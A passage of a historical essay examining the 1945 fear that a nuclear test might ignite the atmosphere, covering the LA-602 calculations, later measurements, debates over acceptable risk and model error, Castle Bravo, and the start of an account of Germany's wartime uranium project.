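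The unknown that mattered most was the cross section, which measures how likely two nuclei are to react. It works like the size of a target: a larger cross section means more frequent reactions. The usual unit is the barn, or 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Since nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen on nitrogen, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did the calculation twice, with different assumptions:

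- Constant cross section: Every pair of nuclei that meets within an area of 2 barns fuses, whatever its energy. This ignores the Coulomb barrier completely, so it greatly exaggerates the danger at low temperatures.
- Gamow cross section: The cross section is 2 barns above the barrier. Below it, the cross section falls with the Gamow factor, which is the probability of tunnelling through.

They took the 2 barns from the size of the nuclei. With the constant cross section, the energy gained per nitrogen nucleus is

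gain = ½ × n × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section and v is the average speed at which the nuclei approach one another. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Since v grows with the square root of the temperature, this becomes

gain ≈ 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond

with T in MeV. At 10 MeV each nitrogen nucleus supplies about 1.3 MeV every microsecond. The Gamow version gives far less energy at low temperatures, but approaches the same result when most nuclei have enough energy to clear the barrier.

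Could the true cross section have been much larger than 2 barns? Physicists had been surprised in this way by another reaction. In 1943 a team at Purdue University measured the fusion of deuterium with tritium, a still heavier isotope of hydrogen. Chadwick and colleagues report that the cross section was so large that Bethe did not believe it at first. Measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 found it to be a hundred times that of deuterium fusing with deuterium. The reason was a resonance, a close match between the energy of the colliding nuclei and an energy level of the nucleus they briefly form.

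A resonance could not have made so much difference to nitrogen at 10 MeV. In quantum mechanics, a particle also behaves as a wave. Slow, light nuclei have wavelengths much larger than the nuclei, so a resonance can make their cross section far larger than their physical size. Nitrogen nuclei at 10 MeV have wavelengths smaller than the nucleus, so the size of the nucleus sets a fairly firm upper limit on their cross section. Wiescher calls the LA-602 estimate crude but thinks it most likely gave a reliable maximum.

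Hydrogen was another possible fuel. Ordinary air contains little of it, but an explosion over the sea could throw up clouds of steam, and the hydrogen nuclei in the steam might react with nitrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that only two such reactions would release enough energy to matter, and one of them needed nitrogen-15, which is rare. The cross section for hydrogen hitting nitrogen could not exceed the 2 barns they had already allowed for nitrogen hitting nitrogen. They made a similar argument about the neutrons, protons and alpha particles that nitrogen fusion produces, which might hit more nitrogen. Some of these cross sections had been measured, and even the peaks for neutrons and alpha particles were only about an eighth of a barn.

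### How hot air loses energy

At these temperatures the air is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. Energy from fusion goes first to the nuclei. It spreads quickly among them because they have similar masses, but it reaches the much lighter electrons more slowly, so the electrons stay a good deal cooler.

When an electron passes close to a nucleus, the electric force bends its path, and the electron gives off an X-ray. This radiation, called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"), was the main energy loss in the LA-602 calculation. The X-rays carry energy out of the hot region, and the electrons take more energy from the nuclei to replace it. To find the rate of loss at a given temperature, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for the electron temperature at which the electrons would gain energy from the nuclei as fast as they radiated it.

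This calculation assumes that air is transparent to the X-rays, so their energy escapes. The assumption may seem strange, because the fireball of a real bomb is opaque at first. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the Trinity fireball held its heat in for this reason. Would hot air that trapped its X-rays keep enough energy to burn?

Opaque air could not sustain the reaction either, because radiation can absorb an enormous amount of energy without getting very hot. LA-602 makes this point in general terms, and a rough calculation supports it. If every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic centimetre of air fused and all the energy stayed there, the total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁰ MeV. Nearly all of it would become radiation, and the temperature would settle at around 16 million degrees, or 0.0014 MeV. At that temperature, nitrogen nuclei have practically no chance of crossing the Coulomb barrier.

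### The safety factor

The three summed up their comparison in one number, the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

The reaction dies out if the safety factor is above 1. When the calculation includes the Coulomb barrier, the factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures because so few nuclei fuse. It drops quickly as the air gets hotter and more nuclei can cross the barrier. The abstract of LA-602, which Wiescher quotes, gives the lowest value as "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature". Above that temperature, the energy gain grows only with the speed of the nuclei, and the losses grow at least as fast.

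At 10 MeV, each nitrogen nucleus would supply about 1.3 MeV per microsecond, while the electrons would radiate away about 2.1 MeV per nitrogen nucleus in the same time. The safety factor would therefore be about 1.6. The abstract calls the decline in the safety factor "disquieting", which is understandable given how small this margin is.

But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller got the safety factor of 1.6 after making several assumptions that favoured ignition. They assumed that every collision above the barrier produced a fusion, that every fusion released the maximum energy, and that this energy stayed where it was released. They also left out the expansion of the hot air, which would have cooled it. If the true cross section at 10 MeV were 1 barn instead of 2, the gain would halve and the safety factor would double to 3.2. The air would also first have to reach 10 MeV, or about 116 billion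 degrees.

### How large a bomb it would take

To set fire to the air, a bomb would have to heat a large enough volume of it to such a temperature. If the hot region were too small, the alpha particles from fusion would escape and take their energy with them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres on average before giving up its energy. The hot region had to be at least that large, so they calculated the energy needed to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius.

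The scan of LA-602 is hard to read in places, but the figures can be checked against one another.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Volume of a sphere 57 metres in radius | about 780,000 cubic metres |
| Nuclei in that much air | 4 × 10³¹ |
| Electrons | 3 × 10³² |
| Average energy of a nucleus at a temperature of 10 MeV | 15 MeV |
| Energy needed for the nuclei alone | 6 × 10³² MeV |
| Energy needed with the cooler electrons included | about 7.5 × 10³² MeV |
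| Energy from the complete fission of 1 kilogram | 5 × 10²⁶ MeV |
| Material that would have to fission completely | about 1.5 million kilograms |

Trinity had the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, the energy released by the fission of roughly one kilogram of material. A bomb that could heat the sphere would have to be about 1.5 million times as powerful, or some 30,000 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

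Even that assumes all the bomb's energy heats the air in the right way. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, because most of it turns into radiation. On that assumption, the bomb would need 150 million kilograms of material, and Trinity fell short by a factor of more than a hundred million.

For Trinity, this argument about size is much more reassuring than the safety factor, because it hardly depends on the cross section. If the three had badly underestimated how readily nitrogen fuses, the true safety factor could have been dangerously lower than 1.6. But even if air could ignite at 1 MeV instead of 10, heating the same sphere would still require more than 100,000 kilograms of completely fissioned material, and Trinity fissioned about one kilogram.

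The size argument is weaker for the reaction that Teller first raised, in which two nitrogen nuclei become oxygen and carbon. Oxygen and carbon nuclei carry more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner, so a sphere about 7 metres in radius, with less than a five-hundredth of the larger sphere's volume, might be enough. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of around 2,800 kilograms of fissile material, or about 55 megatons. That is close to the yield of the Tsar Bomba, although no real bomb could put all its energy into heating that sphere of air.

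The oxygen and carbon reaction releases only about 10.5 MeV, so with everything else unchanged its lowest safety factor would be higher, at about 2.7. A huge bomb might in principle heat a small ball of air to 10 MeV, but the air would still radiate energy much faster than this reaction could replace it.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb. Deuterium nuclei have only one proton, so electrons passing them give off less radiation, and more of the energy could stay in the particles' motion. Nobody in 1946 was building a bomb anywhere near large enough to ignite the air, but Teller wanted to build much larger ones than the project had used in the war.

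### Compton scattering and the remaining doubts

A larger ball of hot air would have another way to lose energy. X-rays mostly escape from a small ball without hitting anything, but in a large one they are likely to collide with electrons on the way out, an effect called Compton scattering. Given the number of electrons in air, an X-ray would travel about 40 metres between these collisions.

In a typical collision of this kind, a very hot electron gives energy to the X-ray. The radiation carries that energy away, and the electrons draw still more from the nuclei. A bigger fire would lose more energy this way, so even if a reaction started, it would go out before spreading more than a few hundred metres. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the abstract's conclusion that this energy loss would make a chain reaction impossible even with bombs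 of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

The end of LA-602 is more cautious than its abstract. The paper's calculation of how the reaction would spread treated the burning region as a flat wave moving through the air, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They also warned that a reaction confined to a few hundred metres could still cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. They wrote that the complexity of their argument and its lack of a satisfactory experimental basis "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

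The first of these doubts does not seem very serious. A more complicated kind of burning would still have to get its energy from the same nuclei and would lose it through the same radiation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found the arguments convincing and the underlying physics well established. He also noted that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of disaster and no basis for calculating one. The absence of measurements, however, was a real gap, and it mattered more once governments began planning bombs hundreds or thousands of times as powerful as the Trinity bomb.

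### Later checks

In March 1946, before LA-602 was finished, Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the coming American bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Bridgman, an expert on the physics of high pressures who would win a Nobel Prize that year, was afraid that the bomb to be exploded underwater might start fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics. Admiral William Blandy, who was in charge of the tests, assured the public that the bomb "will not start a chain-reaction in the water". The underwater test took place that July and did not start one.

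Seawater is much denser than air, so its nuclei are closer together, but its main ingredients make poor fusion fuel. Wiescher explains that fusion between hydrogen and oxygen nuclei releases little energy and is extremely rare. Deuterium is much better fuel, but the sea contains very little of it.

The missing nitrogen measurements came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the American nuclear programme after the war, paid for a new cyclotron there that could accelerate nuclei as heavy as nitrogen. It began operating in 1952, the year the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb. A young physicist named Alexander Zucker ran the experiments, which measured how readily nitrogen fused with nitrogen and oxygen with oxygen. For security reasons, nobody told him and his colleagues directly why the government wanted the measurements.

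Wiescher and Langanke report that the experiments showed nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. The real safety factor was therefore higher than the three had calculated. Later measurements suggest that the cross section probably never rises above 1 barn. The Oak Ridge results also answered the main objection to the original calculation, that its most important number came from theory. They show that the wartime physicists were right, but they came at least seven years after Trinity, so the physicists did not have this evidence in 1945.

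The difficulty of building a hydrogen bomb gave another reason to think the air was safe. At the 1942 Berkeley meeting, Oppenheimer's group believed that one method of igniting deuterium "can be guaranteed to work", as quoted by Chadwick and colleagues. Success took ten years and a very different design. A deuterium nucleus has one proton and a nitrogen nucleus has seven, so the electrical repulsion between two nitrogen nuclei is 49 times as strong at the same distance. If physicists had such trouble igniting deuterium on purpose, a bomb was very unlikely to ignite nitrogen by accident. The group had overestimated how easily fusion would start, and the same mistake would have made the danger to the atmosphere look greater than it was.

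In 1975, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived interest in the subject when he warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the sea. He wanted someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible" and that probability had nothing to do with it.

Four years later, Weaver and Wood (1979), two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, published a more general analysis, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They looked for the conditions under which a fusion reaction could travel any distance through a planet's atmosphere or ocean. To cover both trapped and escaping radiation, they considered cases in which the matter and the radiation have similar temperatures and cases in which the matter is much hotter. They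 concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain such a reaction "under any circumstances".

Weaver and Wood also calculated that an ocean would need about one part of deuterium in 300 to burn, twenty times the concentration in the Earth's seas. Even then, igniting it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, or about 400,000 Tsar Bombas.

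## How small a risk of ending the world was small enough?

The only surviving numerical answer from the Manhattan Project is second-hand. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the bomb if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. People still quote this figure, but probably no one calculated it, and Compton may never have said it.

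### Three in a million

Compton described his lakeside talk with Oppenheimer in a memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), and again to Buck, whose article appeared in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. He thought that setting fire to the air or the sea would be the ultimate catastrophe, and that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk it.

The number comes near the end of Buck's article, in a paragraph that Inside Science reprints. Buck quoted Compton's remark about slavery directly but paraphrased the number. She wrote that he would not have gone on if the calculated chance had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the figure turned out to be "slightly less". The limit and the result were almost the same, which would be quite a coincidence if Compton had really set the limit first.

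Nobody has published a calculation that could have produced the number. LA-602 contains no probability of disaster, only a safety factor. To turn a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller would have had to estimate how likely each of their assumptions was to be wrong, and by how much. Hawkins's official history, quoted in Nautilus, also gives only a ratio, with energy losses exceeding gains "by a reasonable factor". The unpublished report of 1943 might contain a probability, but there is no particular reason to think it does. Later writers took the figure from Buck. Dudley repeated it in 1975, and in 2015 Horgan gave it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

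Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of her quotations from him match his memoir almost word for word. This is a reason for suspicion, though people who have written memoirs tend to keep telling the stories in the same words. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe was well placed to know whether the theorists had ever calculated a probability, but he knew less about what Compton had demanded at the lake in 1942, because he had not been there.

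The two remarks also contradict each other. If Nazi rule was better than any chance of ending mankind, then a three-in-a-million chance was too high. Perhaps Compton meant "practically none", and either he or Buck turned that into a number. He probably wanted strong assurance before the project went on. It is unknown whether he ever named a figure, and if he did, whether he had it in mind in 1942 or thought of it years later.

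If Compton did mean it, whether the limit was strict depends on whether we count future generations. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war killed on an average day. By this arithmetic, the risk would have been worth taking for a bomb that ended the war a single day sooner. But the arithmetic leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and anyone who cares about them should want a much lower limit. Compton seems to have cared, since he spoke of "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

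### Bethe's objection

Bethe objected to putting any number on the risk, because he held that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probability. He was right in the sense that whether nitrogen can burn in air is a fixed fact, unlike the result of a dice throw. But a probability can also measure how sure someone is on the available evidence. A doctor can sensibly tell a patient that a lump has a one in ten chance of being cancer, although it already either is or isn't. The physicists of 1945 were in a similar position, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

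Bethe was more cautious soon after the war. Time magazine reported him telling a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely that there will be any possibility" of igniting the air or the sea. By 1976 he also had the Oak Ridge measurements and more than twenty years of hydrogen bomb tests to go on. This evidence justified him in saying "impossible" then, but it doesn't show that he could have been so sure before Trinity, as he claimed in 1991.

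In a comment reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein says he suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down the concern that had remained in 1945. He thinks the idea was harder to dismiss as nonsense at the time than Bethe later suggested.

### The cost of a mistake

Scientists never have complete proof, so they have to decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. Philosophers call the risk of acting on a wrong scientific conclusion inductive risk. The worse the result of a mistake would be, the more evidence scientists should require. A chemist who is 95 per cent sure that a mixture won't explode can reasonably test a drop behind a screen, but it would be reckless to test a tankful in the middle of a city on the same evidence.

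The atomic scientists could make two mistakes. They could declare the air safe when it was not, and kill everyone. Or they could declare it dangerous when it was safe, and give up the bomb for nothing. If p is the probability of ignition, and nobody else is going to explode a bomb anyway, going ahead makes sense only if

p × (loss if the air ignites) < (1 − p) × (loss from giving up the bomb for nothing)

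If ending the world is a million times as bad as needlessly giving up a bomb that would have been safe, the risk of ending it has to be below about one in a million to justify going ahead, or one in a billion if it is a billion times as bad. Physicists rarely need to be that sure of a result.

The right-hand side of the formula also changed during the war. In 1942, giving up the bomb might have left Hitler the only leader with one. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, so a risk worth taking in 1942 might have been too high at the Trinity test. But the physicists had worked on the problem for three years by then, and p had fallen too.

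Inductive risk explains some of what the physicists did. Oppenheimer took Teller's idea to Compton before anyone had properly checked it, which was sensible because a false alarm would have meant only a long train journey. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the dangers in LA-602 for a similar reason, since underestimating them would have been far worse than overestimating them.

But they still had no measurement of nitrogen fusion. Building a cyclotron to measure it in 1943 would have taken time and people away from the bomb, and while Germany seemed to be ahead, delay was dangerous too. That reason for hurrying disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945, although the war with Japan went on.

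### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Physicists can choose every number in a calculation cautiously and still get the wrong answer, because they may have overlooked something or made a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explained why this matters so much when the risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. They were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole that would swallow the earth.

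A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead also has to consider the chance that the argument is flawed, which is called model error. The total risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, disaster is still unlikely, say one in a thousand again. The two parts of the formula then come to:

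| | Chance of disaster in this case | Chance of this case | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 1 in a billion | 999 in 1,000 | about 1 in a billion |
| The argument is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the physicists refined their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. They could lower the total significantly only by checking the argument or finding another one.

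The same applies to Bethe's "impossible", which sets the first row to zero but leaves the second unchanged. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, gives a more recent example. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the black hole risk at the collider, spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A physical theory may well yield such a number, but nobody can be that sure that the theory is right and that they have applied it correctly.

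Ord and colleagues could find only rough indications of how often careful arguments are flawed. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about one or two drug doses in a hundred wrong, even though they know that lives depend on it. An argument for the safety of an earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in New York, needed about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the argument and then repaired it.

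These figures come from outside bomb physics, but they make it hard to believe that a long wartime calculation, whose most important quantity had not been measured, had less than a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw.

It is much harder to say how likely disaster would have been if there was a flaw. Ord and colleagues point out that independent arguments help, because one may still hold if another fails. The physicists had two good arguments against ignition at Trinity, one from the safety factor and one from the size of the bomb, and a serious mistake about nitrogen fusion would barely have affected the second. The two arguments are not completely independent, since both rely on the same nuclear physics.

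If the wartime argument had a one in a hundred chance of a serious flaw, the chance of ignition given such a flaw had to be below three in ten thousand to keep the total risk under Compton's supposed limit of three in a million. The argument about size makes that quite plausible, though nobody can demonstrate it.

One objection to this line of thought is that it seems to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because there must be some minute chance that the argument for its safety is flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. The atomic scientists couldn't dismiss ignition on those grounds, because Teller had proposed a specific mechanism for it.

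The paper recommends having others repeat the work independently. In 1951, six years after Trinity but before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the ignition calculation from first principles. According to Wellerstein, they found some better ways to approach the problem and reached essentially the same conclusion.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. According to Ord and colleagues, its designers had predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel and assumed that the lithium-7, which was hard to separate out, would do nothing. But neutrons from the explosion broke up the lithium-7 too, which caused much more fusion than expected.

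Fallout reached people on the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died. The Americans had closed an area to shipping, but they had drawn its boundary for a smaller explosion, and the boat was outside it. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on plans for nuclear war before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, describes this in *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018). He thinks Bravo went wrong in just the way Fermi had feared at Trinity, through a reaction nobody had foreseen.

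Bravo does show that excellent physicists, working on something they knew to be dangerous, could overlook a reaction that mattered. But they were trying to predict the yield, so the true figure could easily be higher or lower. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were instead looking for an upper limit on the energy that nitrogen could supply. An overlooked reaction would have needed a different fuel to exceed that limit, and they had also considered hydrogen.

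This is a good reply, but an upper limit protects only against the kinds of mistake it allows for, which is why Ord and colleagues argue that conservative assumptions are not enough. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had used a wrong formula for the energy that hot air radiates, their generous guess about nitrogen might not have made up for the error.

The error at Bravo gives a rough test of these safety margins. The yield was about two to four times the prediction. An error that large in the energy balance would have reduced the lowest safety factor in LA-602 from 1.6 to below 1. But it would have made no practical difference to the estimate of how big a bomb would have to be to ignite the atmosphere, because Trinity was more than a hundred million times too small.

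### Who decided, and who knew

As far as anyone knows, a few physicists decided among themselves how small a risk was small enough. Roosevelt had approved building the plants for the bomb in June 1942, a month before the alarm at Berkeley. No known document shows that anyone later told him about the alarm, or told President Truman before the Trinity test. According to Speer, Hitler did hear of a similar worry.

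At least one senior official, Bush's deputy Conant, knew of the possibility that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. When he watched the Trinity test, the flash was so bright and lasted so long that he first thought this had happened. People had joked about it a few minutes earlier. But Conant was not an elected leader, and there is no sign that he raised the matter with one.

The physicists' silence in 1945 is defensible, since presidents don't need to hear about every idea that scientists consider and reject, and most of the physicists thought they had ruled this one out. Their silence is harder to defend in the summer of 1942, when Compton, by his own account, thought that the fate of mankind might depend on the answer.

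Physicists were the right people to estimate the chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But deciding how large a chance was acceptable also required judging how bad a German bomb would be, how much an Allied one would affect the war, and what a government at war owed to the rest of the world. Compton had no special authority on these questions. Roosevelt had a better claim to decide, but even he could not have represented the people of neutral and enemy countries, who would have died too.

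Ellsberg goes further, arguing that the physicists knew they were gambling and that no one told high officials in Washington about the risk. He adds that by July 1945 Japan was certain to lose, so even a one-in-a-million chance of ending all life was unjustifiable.

Ellsberg's most alarming piece of evidence is also his weakest. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog post about his book *The Doomsday Machine*, quotes a remark the book attributes to Fermi, that it would be a miracle if the atmosphere ignited and that the chance of a miracle was "about ten percent". Ellsberg takes this as a serious estimate by the best experimental physicist in the world, but it sounds much more like a joke. Bethe remembered Fermi offering bets on the end of the world to relieve the tension, without believing in it for a moment.

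Ellsberg's conversation with Hawkins, which the post also quotes, is better evidence. Hawkins told him that the theorists never showed before Trinity that the chance was zero, and that the experimentalists would have known the calculations might be wrong or incomplete. Hawkins was less confident here than in the official history he wrote in 1947, but what he said fits Teller's admission to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity. Wellerstein doesn't accept all of Ellsberg's argument, but he agrees that the physicists were more concerned than they later let on. Ellsberg is probably right that some doubt remained and that the physicists knew it, but he has not shown that they thought the chance was anywhere near ten per cent.

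Elected politicians asked about the danger only after three atomic bombs had exploded. In late 1945 Senator Richard Russell, who had seen the idea in the newspapers, asked Groves whether a large number of bombs might turn the earth into a star. Groves said he didn't worry about it, because "if it happens it will be all over" and nobody would have to explain it (exchange reprinted in Ptak 2019). That removes a usual reason for officials to be careful, which is that they will have to answer for their mistakes.

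Groves added that his best advisers were "not a bit worried". The senators could not check this, and he did not always report experts' views reliably. He also told them that doctors considered radiation "a very pleasant way to die" (transcript of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945).

Percy Bridgman made a more serious complaint in his letter to Bethe before the Bikini tests of 1946. He was writing about the risk of setting the sea on fire, but his argument applied more generally. He wrote that "even the best human intellect" lacks the imagination to foresee what will happen in new territory, and that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. His first point described model error, though he didn't use the term. He was more afraid that the public would find out how thin the evidence was and turn against science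 than that the sea would burn.

Taken literally, Bridgman's standard is too strict, because no risk is exactly zero. But he was right about how things looked to an outsider. LA-602 had not yet been written, and the government later kept it secret for decades. Los Alamos forwarded his letter to Groves, but it is unclear whether anything changed as a result. That same month Bethe published an article on whether air or water could explode, so the public at least had his conclusion.

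Within about ten years, the American military and its weapons laboratories were writing down how much risk of a weapon going off by accident they would accept. An article from the Federation of American Scientists discusses two such reports, one by the Army in 1955 and one by the Sandia weapons laboratory in 1957. Nobody has published a comparable wartime document on the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

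## How far did Germany actually get?

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, it had no atomic bomb, no working reactor and no plant for enriching uranium. The scientists of the Uranverein, the German nuclear research program, had known since 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible, but they spent the war on laboratory research, most of it aimed at a reactor. Historians broadly agree on these facts but disagree about why Germany got no further.

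### The uranium club

In April 1939 Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the German army that fission might yield a powerful explosive. He later explained that he wrote because there was no support for scientific research in those days. When the war began, Army Ordnance, which developed the army's weapons, took control of the work and put one of its physicists, Kurt Diebner, in charge. Army Ordnance soon took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin too. The institute's staff thought little of Diebner as a scientist, so Heisenberg came in as an adviser and in practice set the direction of the research.

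The club was a loose collection of laboratories. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) counts fewer than a hundred workers at 22 institutes in 12 cities. Heisenberg supervised reactor experiments in Berlin and Leipzig, Harteck worked on separating isotopes, and Walther Bothe measured nuclear data in Heidelberg. Diebner later ran his own reactor experiments at an army station south of Berlin. About three quarters of the club's work was basic science. The army kept results secret even within the club, and groups working on the same problem never met to compare progress.

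The German scientists worked out early on that there were two possible bomb materials. In December 1939 Heisenberg told the army that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive far stronger than any known. In July 1940 Weizsäcker pointed out that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that should also explode and would be easier to separate. The following year he drafted a patent application that described using this element, now called plutonium, in a bomb. Walker's *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005) uses the draft, which had spent decades in Russian archives, to show that the Berlin scientists knew their research could lead to a bomb.

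The Germans made little progress towards either enriched uranium or plutonium. Harteck and a colleague spent a year and a half trying to separate uranium isotopes in a heated tube, then gave up in 1941 and turned to centrifuges. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that an American expert who studied these centrifuges after the war found them far behind the ones the United States had abandoned in late 1943. Without a reactor, the Germans needed a cyclotron to make even a speck of plutonium, and Bothe did not get one running until 1944. Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, and the German physicist in charge of the one in Paris kept other members of the Uranium Club from using it.

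### Heavy water or graphite

The material that slows the neutrons in a reactor must not absorb too many of them. Heisenberg's theory left two candidates, heavy water and very pure carbon. Fermi used graphite, a form of carbon, and the Germans chose heavy water.

Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and got a figure so high that graphite seemed useless. His mistake is the usual explanation for Germany's choice of heavy water over graphite. In Walker's account, however, another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, then showed that impurities in the graphite had spoiled the result, and told the army directly. The army thought Hanle was probably right but considered purer graphite too expensive, while heavy water looked cheap because Germany had just taken over the Norwegian plant.

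Popp and de Klerk have changed their minds about Germany's choice of heavy water over graphite. In 2023 they called the decision scientifically unconvincing and cited 1947 letters in which Siemens said it could have made purer graphite. In 2026, with Reed, they wrote that Bothe had measured correctly, that German graphite was less pure than American graphite, and that heavy water was the right choice. If they are right, the old story that Bothe blundered is wrong, although the decision still delayed the Germans.

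Heisenberg calculated that a reactor would need about five tonnes of heavy water. The Norwegian plant at first made about 10 kilograms a month, so producing five tonnes would have taken more than forty years. Harteck's improvements eventually raised the rate to 180 kilograms a month, but five tonnes would still have taken 28 months, even without sabotage or air raids.

In the spring of 1940, Harteck tried a quicker approach using 15 tonnes of borrowed frozen carbon dioxide, whose carbon and low temperature make it very effective at slowing neutrons. He asked Diebner and Heisenberg for all the uranium they could spare. They sent him 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. A recent calculation suggests that 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide would have been enough for a chain reaction. According to Popp and de Klerk, Heisenberg admitted after the war that he had opposed the experiment, partly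 because he disliked Harteck's wish to do the whole project at once.

### The decisions of 1942

The army lost interest when the war stopped going well. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, Army Ordnance called in the directors of the institutes and asked for the first time when they could deliver a weapon. It now wanted to focus on research that would produce results within about nine months.

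Diebner and his colleagues summed up the project in a long report the following February. They estimated that an explosion would need roughly 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, close to the American committee's range of 2 to 100 kilograms. The army concluded that neither side would have atomic weapons in time to win the war with them, and handed the project to a civilian body, the Reich Research Council. Harteck and Weizsäcker received call-up papers, and Heisenberg and a colleague had to use connections with senior officers to get the orders cancelled.

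The scientists now had to win support from new patrons. On 26 February Heisenberg gave senior officials a popular lecture in which he compared neutrons to a population, with fission as marriage and capture as death. In ordinary uranium, deaths outnumber births and the population dies out. He told them that in a large enough lump of pure uranium-235, the population would grow enormously in a fraction of a second, making the material an explosive of "quite unimaginable" power.

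He was more cautious on 4 June, when he spoke to a group of generals and Speer, the new armaments minister. He reported that a small Leipzig experiment, with some 600 kilograms of uranium and 150 litres of heavy water, had produced more neutrons than it took in. A version three to six times as wide, he said, should run by itself. He called it "not impossible" that such reactors might one day lead to explosives a million times as powerful as existing ones. But the work depended on getting materials, above all heavy water, and a great deal of science remained to be done.

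Heisenberg also made the same argument about America that Americans were making about Germany. He told Speer that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, so Germany could hardly drop it, and that if the war with America lasted several more years, atomic energy might suddenly decide it. Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, describes Heisenberg as the German who worried most about an American bomb. The previous September, Weizsäcker had passed a Swedish newspaper's report of an Allied bomb project to the German high command.

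Speer took the warning calmly. He concluded that a bomb would not be ready during the war and encouraged the scientists to continue on a modest scale. When he offered to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones, Heisenberg declined because Germany lacked the experience. Thirteen days after this meeting, Roosevelt approved Bush's plan for large-scale development.

### A thousand times smaller

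The table compares the two projects, mostly with figures from Popp and colleagues.

| | Manhattan Project | Uranverein |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | About 125,000 at its peak in 1944 | Fewer than 100 |
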